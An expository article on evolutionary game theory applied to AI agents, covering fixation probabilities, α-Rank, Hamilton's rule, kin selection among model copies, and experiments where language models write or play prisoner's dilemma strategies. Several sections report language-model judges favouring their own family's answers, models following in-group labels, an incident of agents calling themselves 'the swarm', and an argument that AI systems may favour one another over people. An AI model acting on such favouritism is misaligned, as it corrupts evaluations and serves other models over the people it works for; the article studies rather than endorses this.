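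*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared this prediction with the behaviour of language models. It first calculated what would happen in a population of 100 that used the Fermi rule with β = 0.1. The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and two that respond to what happened in the previous round. With all payoffs at a hundredth of their original size, the population spent 27% of its time in the state where everyone always defects, close to the 25% that chance alone would give. This share rose to 61% at the original size and 97% at ten times that size.

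They then had five commercial models play the same game, each against itself, with payoffs from a hundredth to a thousand times the original. The trend was reversed. Across all five models, the share of players whose moves most resembled "always defect" fell from 44% at the smallest payoffs to 28% at the largest. But the models differed widely. Over the same range, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate rose from 27% to 87% and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 65%. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 became less cooperative.

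The result does not refute the evolutionary calculation, which concerns selection among strategies. The experiment shows how fixed models respond to different numbers in a prompt, and no one copied the models according to what they earned. Han and colleagues call the gap descriptive, and they could not establish why the models responded as they did. Oddly, at the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. If a firm shows its agents their points and also replaces them according to those points, a change of units could affect both the agents' behaviour and the intensity of selection.

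### Ranking AI agents by which would replace which

Fixation probabilities also provide a way to rank AI agents. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, imagine a population, usually of 50, in which everyone is the same agent. Occasionally a single copy of a different agent appears, and it either takes over or dies out before the next newcomer arrives. The method has four steps:

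1. Let the agents play one another and record the average payoffs.
2. Calculate the probability that a single copy of each agent would take over a population of each other agent, using the Fermi rule with intensity α.
3. Use these probabilities to work out what share of the time the population would consist of each agent in the long run.
4. Rank the agents by that share, raising α until the ranking stops changing.

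Suppose one agent wins 55% of its games against another. With α = 1, a single copy of the stronger agent takes over a population of the weaker one with probability 9.6%, compared with 2% if only chance were involved. A single copy of the weaker agent takes over a population of the stronger one with probability 0.07%. With α = 10, the stronger agent's probability rises to 63%, and the weaker agent practically never takes over.

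Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The version with all three of the program's main components got the entire long-run share. They also ranked 56 snapshots of a later program, AlphaZero, taken as it learned chess. The final snapshot came first with a share of 39%, but one from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

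α-Rank is most useful when agents beat one another in a cycle, as the moves in rock-paper-scissors do. Most leaderboards give each agent a single strength score, which cannot represent such a cycle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), for example, ranks language-model agents across ten games with the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts each match from the two agents' strengths. For rock-paper-scissors, α-Rank gives each move a third of the time and shows which move replaces which.

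At high α, however, the ranking depends on which agent wins each matchup and hardly at all on the margin. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash equilibrium is to play the three moves with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank still gives each a third. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that evaluators rarely know the exact payoffs and have to estimate them from a sample of games. If two agents are almost equal, a few lucky wins could reverse the estimate of which one tends to replace the other.

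α-Rank also has a limitation in games where agents can cooperate. In its version for a single population, an agent's fitness is what it earns against the other type, without the payoffs between copies of the same type. This does no harm in chess, where copies of one program break even against each other. In the firm, a defector earns 1.4 against a reciprocator and the reciprocator earns 0.9, so α-Rank would place defectors first. Yet in the Moran process reciprocators can displace defectors, because they do so well against one another.

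### Which N belongs in the formula

A handful of developers produce the most advanced AI models, while millions of instances run at once. The population size to use in the formula depends on what is being copied.

If developers copy practices from one another, such as ways of training models, the population size N is the number of developers. With six developers, a practice that starts with one adopter has a 21% chance of spreading to all of them if it is 10% better than the usual practice, 17% if it is equally good, and 13% if it is 10% worse. Selection favors the better practice only weakly, so the fact that every developer uses a practice is weak evidence that it works best.

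If individual agents copy prompts or strategies from one another, the population size N can be in the millions. At that size, a variant that is 10% worse has practically no chance of taking over, and one that is 10% better has a 9% chance each time it appears. A large population also produces more variants. If the better one appears ten separate times, there is a 61% chance that at least one of its lines escapes early extinction.

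For a trait that depends on a model's weights, the population size N is closer to the number of separately maintained models than to the number of instances. The instances of one model change or disappear together, so N is small even when a million instances run the same few models.

The formula also assumes that removal is random and that fitness only shifts the odds of being copied. This may roughly describe customers who choose for many different reasons, but not the firm's original policy of always copying the best earner and removing the worst.

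Small populations also change which behaviours selection favours. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which type A earns 3.1 against its own kind and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against its own kind. In a very large population, A does better than B whatever the mix. But in a population of 12, a lone A earns 1.02 while each B earns an average of 1.18, because one of B's eleven partners is the A, against which it earns 3. In populations of up to 21, selection favours B over A whether A is rare or common. A has the advantage at every mix only in populations of 102 or more. A practice that would spread among thousands of companies may therefore fail among a few developers because it helps their rivals too much. For the same reason, harming rivals can be an advantage in a small group.

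## When cooperation spreads, and what changes among copies of one model

In the donation game, defectors take over because they receive as much help as cooperators do. In *Human cooperation*, Rand and Nowak (2013) call a pattern of interaction that can reverse this result a "mechanism". The simplest is assortment, in which agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance.

### Hamilton's rule

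Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If cooperators have a share x, a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner cooperates with probability (1 − r)x. The average payoffs are

b[r + (1 − r)x] − c for a cooperator, and

b(1 − r)x for a defector.

The difference is rb − c, whatever the mix. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors exactly when

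rb > c

Suppose half the firm's agents are cooperators, b = 3 and c = 1, and the firm assigns partners so that 70% of agents work with their own type. A cooperator then earns 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1, and a defector earns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If only 60% work with their own type, cooperators earn 0.8 and defectors earn 1.2.

Hamilton derived this inequality, now called Hamilton's rule, in 1964 for animals that help their relatives. In that setting, c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already joked about jumping into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which helping breaks even.

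Biologists define relatedness in this rule as the slope of the best-fitting line when each partner's trait is plotted against the agent's own. If cooperators score 1 and defectors score 0, the slope is the share of cooperators' partners that cooperate minus the share of defectors' partners that cooperate. When 70% of the firm's agents work with their own type, the slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is the r in the payoffs above. Relatedness depends only on the trait in question, measured relative to the population average. Two human strangers share almost all their DNA, but their relatedness is about zero, because a stranger is no more likely than anyone else to carry a rare gene for helping.

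### Five conditions for cooperation

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, set Hamilton's rule beside similar conditions for four other mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Why cooperators get more of the help | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | Partners tend to carry the same trait | r > c/b | Siblings qualify, cousins do not |
| **Direct reciprocity** | The same partner returns the help | w > c/b, where w is the chance of another round | More than 1.5 rounds on average |
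| **Indirect reciprocity** | Third parties help those with a good reputation | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation | Knowing more than one reputation in three |
| **Network reciprocity** | Cooperators form clusters | b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours | At most two neighbours each |
| **Group selection** | Groups with more cooperators grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | Ten teams of 10 qualify, five teams of 20 do not |

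None of these requires agents that think. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* goes through all five for cells in a tumour.

The condition for direct reciprocity comes from comparing reciprocators with a single defector among them. Reciprocators earn b − c per round, for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The defector earns b in the first round and nothing afterwards. With w = 0.5, b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators earn 4 and the defector earns 3. The condition for reciprocators to spread among defectors is stricter. By the one-third law, a lone reciprocator in a large population of defectors does better than chance only if b/c > (3 − 2w)/w. With the same b and c, w must exceed 0.6, which means an average of more than 2.5 rounds.

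Indirect reciprocity has the same two thresholds, with q in place of w. If agents know half of all reputations (q = 1/2) and refuse to help known defectors, a cooperator among cooperators earns 2 and a lone defector earns 1.5. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) emphasize in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* that this demands a lot of cognition, because someone has to watch, remember and judge. A shared log could do much of this for AI agents, but an agent could escape a bad reputation if it can return under a new name.

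In the model behind the last row of the table, agents reproduce within their own group in proportion to their payoffs. A group that reaches its maximum size sometimes splits in two, and another group then disappears. Defectors increase their share of every mixed group, but groups of cooperators reach the maximum size sooner. The formula assumes weak selection and rare splits.

The network rule applies under the narrowest conditions. It assumes that an agent disappears at random and that its k neighbours compete to fill the vacancy. Each cooperator pays c per neighbour to give that neighbour b. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, who derived the rule in 2006, showed that a cooperator next to the vacancy has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector in the same position. The cooperator therefore receives an extra b but pays ck in total.

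If the firm instead chooses an agent to copy first and the copy then displaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large b is. The help goes to the same neighbours that the helper's copies have to displace, and the two effects cancel. Under the earlier rule, Peter Taylor and colleagues showed in 2007 that when N agents have k neighbours each and their network positions are all alike, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With four neighbours each, the benefit must exceed about 4.3 times the cost among 100 agents and 10 times the cost among 12. If each of the 12 agents has six neighbours, no benefit is large enough. In a different game, a variant of Hawk-Dove, Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that placing agents on a grid often reduces cooperation.

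### Whether everything is assortment

Biologists disagree about how many separate mechanisms there are. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, an article about reindeer that nurse one another's calves, summarizes a different classification by Lehmann and Keller. In it, help can be advantageous because it is a by-product of self-interest, because it makes return help more likely, because helper and recipient share genes, or because others force or trick the helper. Networks and groups have no separate category, since they promote cooperation largely by placing agents among their own type.

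Direct reciprocity is harder to fit into Hamilton's rule. Even when reciprocators and defectors meet at random, so that r = 0, reciprocators receive more help, because giving help makes an agent more likely to receive it. Fletcher and Doebeli argued in 2009 that this is also a form of assortment, since agents that carry a trait for helping tend to be the ones that receive help. Defined this way, assortment is a general explanation of cooperation, but it no longer implies that the partners are related. Reciprocity can work between species, for example, or between people and machines.

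The disagreement became a public quarrel after Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* in 2010. They argued that Hamilton's inclusive fitness works only under narrow conditions, such as weak selection and effects that simply add up, and that ordinary calculations of natural selection make it unnecessary. In 2011, more than 130 biologists signed a reply arguing that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection and has made successful predictions, including the ratio of males to females that insect colonies raise.

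With the firm's original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and r = 0.4, cooperators gain on defectors while they make up less than a third of the population, and lose ground above that. The rule rb > c cannot produce this result with fixed b and c, because the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does. Estimating b and c as regression slopes too makes the rule hold for any game, but b and c then change with the mix of types. Allen, Nowak and Wilson objected in 2013 that such a rule describes an outcome after the fact and cannot predict it. Their objection is fair for complicated games, but the simple rule still holds where costs and benefits are additive. For AI agents, it seems safest to start from the actual payoffs and pairings and treat rb > c as a shortcut.

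### Would copies of one model help one another?

Kin selection requires variation in helping, so instances of one AI model are not ideal candidates for it just because their weights are identical. If all 100 of the firm's agents run the same weights under the same prompt, helping does not vary, so selection has nothing to act on and the regression slope is undefined.

Suppose instead that the firm fine-tunes one model into two versions. Fifty agents run a version that helps its partners, and the other fifty run one that accepts help without giving any. Any two agents share nearly all their learned behaviour and code. But if they meet at random, their relatedness for helping is zero, and the helpers earn c less than the others on every task. If the firm builds each team from a single version, relatedness is 1 and helpers do better whenever b exceeds c.

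Helpers could also produce assortment by recognizing one another. With random meetings, a version that helped only copies of itself would earn (b − c)x on average, where x is its share of the population. The other version would earn nothing, so helping would spread from any starting share. Biologists call a cue that allows this recognition a "green beard". It works only while the versions that have the cue also help. If the cue were writing style, a third fine-tuned version that kept the style but stopped helping would receive b without incurring c.

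The next difficulty is that an instance leaves no offspring. It handles its requests and stops, and the next instance starts from the same stored weights no matter how well the last one did. *Evolution of Cooperation*, an article about kin selection and reciprocity, explains that a sterile worker ant passes on the genes it shares with the queen by helping her have more offspring. An instance is in a similar position, but its help counts only if people or other systems then run more copies of its weights or derive more models from them. The b and c in Hamilton's rule must therefore measure future copies, so points and finished tasks count only if they lead to copies.

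Whether they do depends on how customers and developers choose models. If a company compares models by the output of whole teams, a model whose instances help one another may win the contract. If it tests one instance at a time, the score leaves out help given to other instances, and the time spent helping counts against the model. Helping can also reduce the number of copies. If 60 cooperative instances can do the work of 100, a customer with a fixed amount of work will rent 60. The model gains copies only if its efficiency attracts enough new work.

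So selection could favour helping among copies, for instance in a market for teams that each run a single model. But this depends on how people assemble and buy the teams, and the models might become disposed to help any teammate, not just copies. If a model has only worked with its own copies, both dispositions lead to the same behaviour, so selection can't favour one over the other.

Copies may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to kin selection. Given the same input, two instances of one model tend to act alike. In the firm's prisoner's dilemma, they will mostly either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 point each, so an agent that takes this into account has a reason to cooperate. Acting alike can also do harm, as when two instances make the same mistake and neither catches it.

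Shared goals are a separate reason for agents to cooperate. Two agents repairing the same program have reason to help each other even if they run different models, while two copies of one model have opposed goals when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller. An experimenter could therefore separate the effects of shared goals from those of running the same model by giving copies opposed tasks, or by giving different models a common one.

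### Kinship between AI systems and people

Hendrycks applies kin selection to AI systems as a whole and predicts that it will tend to make them "nepotistic toward one another, not toward us". But Hendrycks misstates Hamilton's rule, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness, when in fact the ratio must be less than relatedness. People and AI systems have a relatedness of zero, so any costly help would satisfy the reversed rule, and selection would favour AI systems that sacrificed themselves for people. Under the correct rule, zero relatedness rules out kin-selected help for people, as Hendrycks concludes.

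The claim that AI systems will favour one another needs more support. Hendrycks bases it on their being more similar to one another than to people, but relatedness depends on whether a partner is more likely than the average competitor to carry the trait. AI systems compete to be copied mainly with other AI systems, and one chosen at random is no more related to a given system than the average competitor is. Kin selection could favour loyalty within a lineage, at the expense of rival AI models as well as people. Hendrycks adds that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and warns that AI systems might treat people as people treat cows. But people eat cows despite sharing much of their DNA, which is a reason not to measure kinship by general similarity.

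A model's zero relatedness to people removes one possible reason to help them but leaves the others in place, so it does not predict hostility. As long as people decide which weights to copy, a model can gain more copies by being useful to them than by favouring other models. This protects people less when they cannot tell which of the two a model is doing, or when AI systems decide which weights to copy.

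### Experiments on favouritism between models

Language models tend to favour text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and each model saw every pair in both orders. When GPT-4 wrote the model's version, the five models chose it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Human raters, who did not know which text was which, chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. There were only 13 raters, all research assistants, so the human figures are rough, but the gap for products is very large.

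These averages do not show whether each model favoured its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results by comparing every writer with every chooser. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's general appeal and each chooser's liking for model-written text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true figure could be zero. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of five points. Żatuchin declares a competing interest, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the counts are public. The five models are also old; the newest dates from 2024.

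Newer models seem to favour their own answers when they act as judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 200 simulated consultations, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on the length of the conversation.

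Comparing rankings of the same answer prevents a model from looking biased merely because it writes good answers. It does not show whether a judge favors its own model's answers because of who wrote them or because it prefers that kind of answer, since a model presumably writes the kind of answer it also rates highly. Doctors have not yet checked which judges were right. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges who wrote each answer, the effect weakened slightly, by 0.09 positions. If the judges had been deliberately favoring their own model, this information should have strengthened the effect.

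Familiarity explains part of the pattern. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models. Judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for how probable each text was under the judging model shrank the effect by 61%. Models from one family assign high probability to similar text, so they can favour each other's writing without identifying its source.

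Uncertainty can also look like self-preference, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer when it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose that answer too. On average, this uncertainty effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

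To remove the influence of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own choices once the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little for a useful comparison. But labeling a set of choices "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points, whoever had made it. This differs from what Ansari and colleagues found with names, perhaps because "your own" directly identifies the choices as the judge's, while a model name does so only if the judge knows its own name.

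Labels can affect whose answers a model adopts, as well as its preferences. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with a single correct answer, together with the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants like the model, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The difference between the unlabelled and human conditions was not statistically reliable. The experimenters also divided participants arbitrarily into blue and green groups. Models followed participants of their own colour 16.4% of the time and those of the other colour 4.2% of the time. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of these differences became too small to distinguish from chance.

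The colour groups are the clearest reason not to read such favouritism as kin selection. A colour assigned in a prompt has nothing to do with weights or ancestry, yet it changed the models' answers about as much as the AI label did and led them to reject outsiders more strongly. Learning from human writing, which is full of people siding with their own group, may be enough to explain the pattern. The same caution applies to an incident at Hugging Face. According to an investigation cited by Soffer and colleagues, agents there called themselves "the swarm" and came under pressure to follow the group's norms, even to the point of dying for the group. Worker ants also sacrifice themselves for their colony, but their behaviour evolved over many generations in which it spread the genes responsible for it.

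To find kin selection, researchers would have to show that earlier versions of a model differed in how much they favoured their own lineage, that this favouritism led to more copies of the lineage, and that the more partial versions spread for that reason. The experiments compare finished models at one moment, so they cannot show this. The judges also give up nothing by preferring a text, so there is no cost c for relatedness to outweigh.

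Favouritism that began as familiarity could still influence future selection. Developers use language models to grade answers and to choose training data for later models. If a judge gives higher marks to text from its own model family, and a developer trains the next model on the winning answers, that model inherits more of the family's habits. Researchers could test this by following several generations of models and checking whether lineages whose judges favour their own family more strongly leave more descendants than the quality of their answers would explain.

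## Strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, from Axelrod to language models

The firm's reciprocators play tit-for-tat, a strategy that became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 and later described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

### Axelrod's tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod asked game theorists to write programs for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the firm's. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself. The shortest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points per match, where constant mutual cooperation would have given 600. The top eight programs were never the first to defect. The lowest-scoring of them averaged 472 points, and the best of the other programs averaged 401.

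Axelrod published the results, invited new entries and received 62. Each round now had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect on the final move. Tit-for-tat won again. Programs that never defected first took 14 of the top 15 places and only one of the bottom 15.

Tit-for-tat cannot earn more than its partner in any match, since it defects only after the partner has. It won because it earned a lot with many partners, and that depended on who else had entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if someone had entered it. It came 24th in the second, where other programs exploited its tolerance of single defections.

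Axelrod then used the scores from the second tournament to simulate 1,000 generations with a step-by-step version of the replicator equation. The only program in the top 15 that was ever the first to defect did well early on by exploiting weak programs, but it declined once those disappeared, much as the firm's defectors did. Tit-for-tat became the most common program and was still growing faster than any other at the end.

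### Errors and forgiveness

Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat and one of them defects by mistake. The other copies the defection on the next task, just as the first goes back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns defecting. A second mistake can restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. Rarer mistakes delay the effect, but in a long enough match each of the four possible outcomes still occurs a quarter of the time, so the agents average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per task instead of 3.

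Generous tit-for-tat avoids the problem by sometimes cooperating after a defection, but too much generosity invites exploitation. An agent that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points on the first task and loses 3 on the next unless its partner forgives it. Defecting therefore raises its total score, on average, if the chance of forgiveness is above 1/3. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Nowak and Sigmund simulated many strategies playing with errors. Defectors spread first, then tit-for-tat displaced them, and finally generous tit-for-tat took over with a forgiveness rate of about 1/3.

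A year later, Nowak and Sigmund reported that another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, could do better. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If one of two such agents defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both now earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, because after defecting once by accident, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from building up by drift, as they can among generous agents, and making it easier for defectors to invade.

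The weakness of win-stay lose-shift is that it cooperates with a constant defector on every second task. With the firm's payoffs, the defector then averages 3 points per task, the same as win-stay lose-shift agents earn from one another. A more cautious version, which cooperates after mutual defection only 90% of the time, lowers the defector's average to 2.9 points.

### Why no strategy is safe from every sequence of invaders

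*No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) proved that if future rounds matter enough, then for any strategy without randomness or errors, some combination of other strategies can invade it.

Their example for tit-for-tat uses two invaders. The first, tit-for-two-tats, always cooperates among tit-for-tat agents and earns 3 points per task, so selection doesn't remove it. The second, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects on the first task and then copies its partner. Over ten tasks, it and tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection, so it and the suspicious agent both cooperate from the second task on. Tit-for-two-tats then averages 2.7 points and its suspicious partner 3.2. As long as a few suspicious agents keep appearing, tit-for-two-tats has an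 advantage over tit-for-tat. Once tit-for-two-tats is common, the suspicious strategy can spread too, because its 3.2 points exceed the 3 that tit-for-two-tats agents earn with each other.

The proof relies on ties between strategies that behave alike until someone defects. Boyd showed in 1989 that errors can remove these ties, because every strategy then has to respond to occasional defections. So although errors ruin tit-for-tat, they also allow some other strategies to be evolutionarily stable.

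### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised game theorists by showing, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. An extortionate strategy uses this to take a larger share of any gains above the 1 point per round that mutual defection gives.

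In one of their examples, the extortioner always gains three times as much above 1 point as its partner. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after its partner has exploited it and 7/26 after it has exploited its partner. After mutual defection, it never cooperates. The partner's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives the partner 1.91 points and the extortioner 3.73. Played against other strategies for long enough, it gives these averages:

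| Payoff to the row type | Against cooperators | Against tit-for-tat | Against extortioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 1.91 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Extortioner** | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner never does worse than its partner in the long run, but extortion spreads poorly. Extortioners can invade unconditional cooperators, but an extortioner among tit-for-tat agents earns 1 point while they earn 3. If extortioners become common, they earn only 1 point from one another, and a cooperator among them earns almost twice as much. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund concluded in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2013) that extortion can succeed in very small populations, where beating one's partner matters more. In large populations, it mainly helps the population move from defection to cooperation. Extortioners do as well as defectors among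 defectors, so they can increase by chance, and cooperators can then invade them.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The first prompt asked for a strategy directly, and the second had the model criticize and revise its answer to the first. The third presented the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation, without game theory terms. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about academics who could hide their findings, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

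ChatGPT-4o turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. The three attitudes then competed in a Moran process with 12 agents. Each agent passed its attitude on to its offspring and drew a new strategy with that attitude for each match. Some runs began with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. Half the conditions added noise, which reversed each move with 10% probability.

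Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models, running the process 500 times per condition. In runs with an even start, aggressive agents would take over 33% of the time by chance alone. They took over in 4% to 19% of runs with the two older models and in 2% to 27% with the newer ones. Cooperation was the most common outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of newer model and prompt.

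When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents would take over in 67% of runs by chance alone. Without noise, they took over in fewer than 67% of runs for every combination of newer model and prompt. With noise, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

The payoffs from these matches show why. The table applies the ESS test for invasion by cooperators to seven of the 12 combinations, using the payoffs without noise:

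| Model and prompt | Cooperator against aggressors | Aggressors among themselves | Aggressive takeovers, even start | From 8 of 12 | From 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct** | 1.89 | 1.00 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini, direct** | 1.07 | 1.02 | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct** | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct** | 2.40 | 1.99 | 14% | 36% | 63% |
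| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, story** | 1.70 | 2.01 | 19% | 60% | 70% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised** | 1.47 | 1.49 | 21% | 56% | 73% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash, story** | 0.99 | 1.29 | 24% | 65% | 77% |

Cooperators can invade in the first four rows and in the five combinations left out. Aggressors resist them only in the last three rows, which are also the only ones where aggression exceeded 67% with noise. The 70% figure could be due to chance, but 73% and 77% are too high for that.

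A cooperator earned 1.89 points against Claude's aggressive strategies, though a constant defector would have held it to 1 point or less. The aggressive strategies never cooperated with one another, but when they played cooperative ones, each side cooperated in about 30% of rounds. Together with the payoffs, these rates imply that only one side cooperated in about 59% of rounds, and that both almost never cooperated at once. Tit-for-tat produces the same pattern against suspicious tit-for-tat, so many of Claude's "aggressive" strategies were apparently reciprocators that opened with a defection. Their failure shows that Claude wrote weak aggressive strategies, but it doesn't show that aggression loses in general.

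The label "aggressive" can also make strategies sound less cooperative than they are. After Claude had criticized and revised its strategies, aggressive takeovers from an even start rose from 2% to 23%. But the revised aggressive strategies' average cooperation rate was only 16 percentage points below that of the cooperative ones, and they earned 2.43 points from one another, so most of the benefits of cooperation survived when they took over.

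### Chinese models and the effect of noise

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) ran the same experiment in August 2026 with four models from Chinese companies: Qwen3-Max, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. When Qwen3-Max got the direct prompt, its aggressive strategies almost never cooperated. They earned 1.000 against one another, while cooperators earned 0.999 against them, so a population of aggressive strategies can narrowly resist invasion by cooperators. But aggression took over in only 1% of runs that started from an even mix and 19% of those that started with an aggressive majority.

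The two cooperative and two neutral agents in that second case were enough to reverse the outcome. Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, and all four agents earned 3 points from one another, so they averaged 1.54 points at the start, against 1.00 for the eight aggressors. Long matches helped them, because an aggressor's gain in the first round has little effect on its average over 1,000 rounds.

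With noise, however, Qwen3-Max's aggressors took over from a majority in 77% of runs, and the figure ranged from 55% to 80% across the four Chinese models. Noise harms strategies that depend on reciprocity, as the theory predicts. In the original experiment, under the direct prompt, it lowered the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies against one another from 2.99 points to 2.07, close to the 2.25 expected for tit-for-tat.

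Cooperation was the most common outcome in only six of the 12 Chinese combinations. Most of the difference from the Western models lies between cooperative and neutral strategies, which play almost alike, so it does not show that Chinese models are less cooperative. The count also rose from six to nine when DeepSeek V4 redid a tenth of the programs, all of which GPT-5.4 Mini had originally written from the strategies. The share of aggressive takeovers is more reliable, as it changed by at most 4 percentage points for the direct prompt. With that prompt and an even start, it averaged 5% for both Chinese and Western models. Companies within each group differed more, from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek among the Chinese models, and from 2% to 14% among the Western ones.

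### Language models that choose each move

A model that writes a strategy in advance cannot revise it during a match. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead had models choose each move during play, and collected almost 32,000 decisions, each with a written explanation. Most of their seven tournaments began with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies. After each of the first four phases, copies of higher-scoring players replaced copies of lower-scoring ones.

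The tournaments differed in how likely a match was to continue after each round. With the firm's payoffs, tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if that chance is above 50%. It was 90% or 75% in most tournaments, and the models were competitive in those. In the one tournament where it was 25%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16, and the remaining eight agents all played suspicious tit-for-tat. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and died out by the third phase.

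Payne and Alloui-Cros read this as evidence that Gemini adapts to its environment and GPT-4o mini does not. The change in Gemini's play is large enough to be convincing, since Gemini had cooperated on 85% of moves when matches were long. The population results are less reliable, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. They also rounded each strategy's number of agents to a whole number, so a strategy with two agents had to score about 12% above average to gain a third. This rounding may be why no strategy gained or lost an agent in one of the tournaments with a 75% chance of another round.

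### Strategies passed on as text

Tit-for-tat requires repeated meetings with the same partner. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models could develop indirect reciprocity when no two agents met more than once. Twelve agents started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a donor could give up some of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. Donors had information about how their recipients had behaved towards others.

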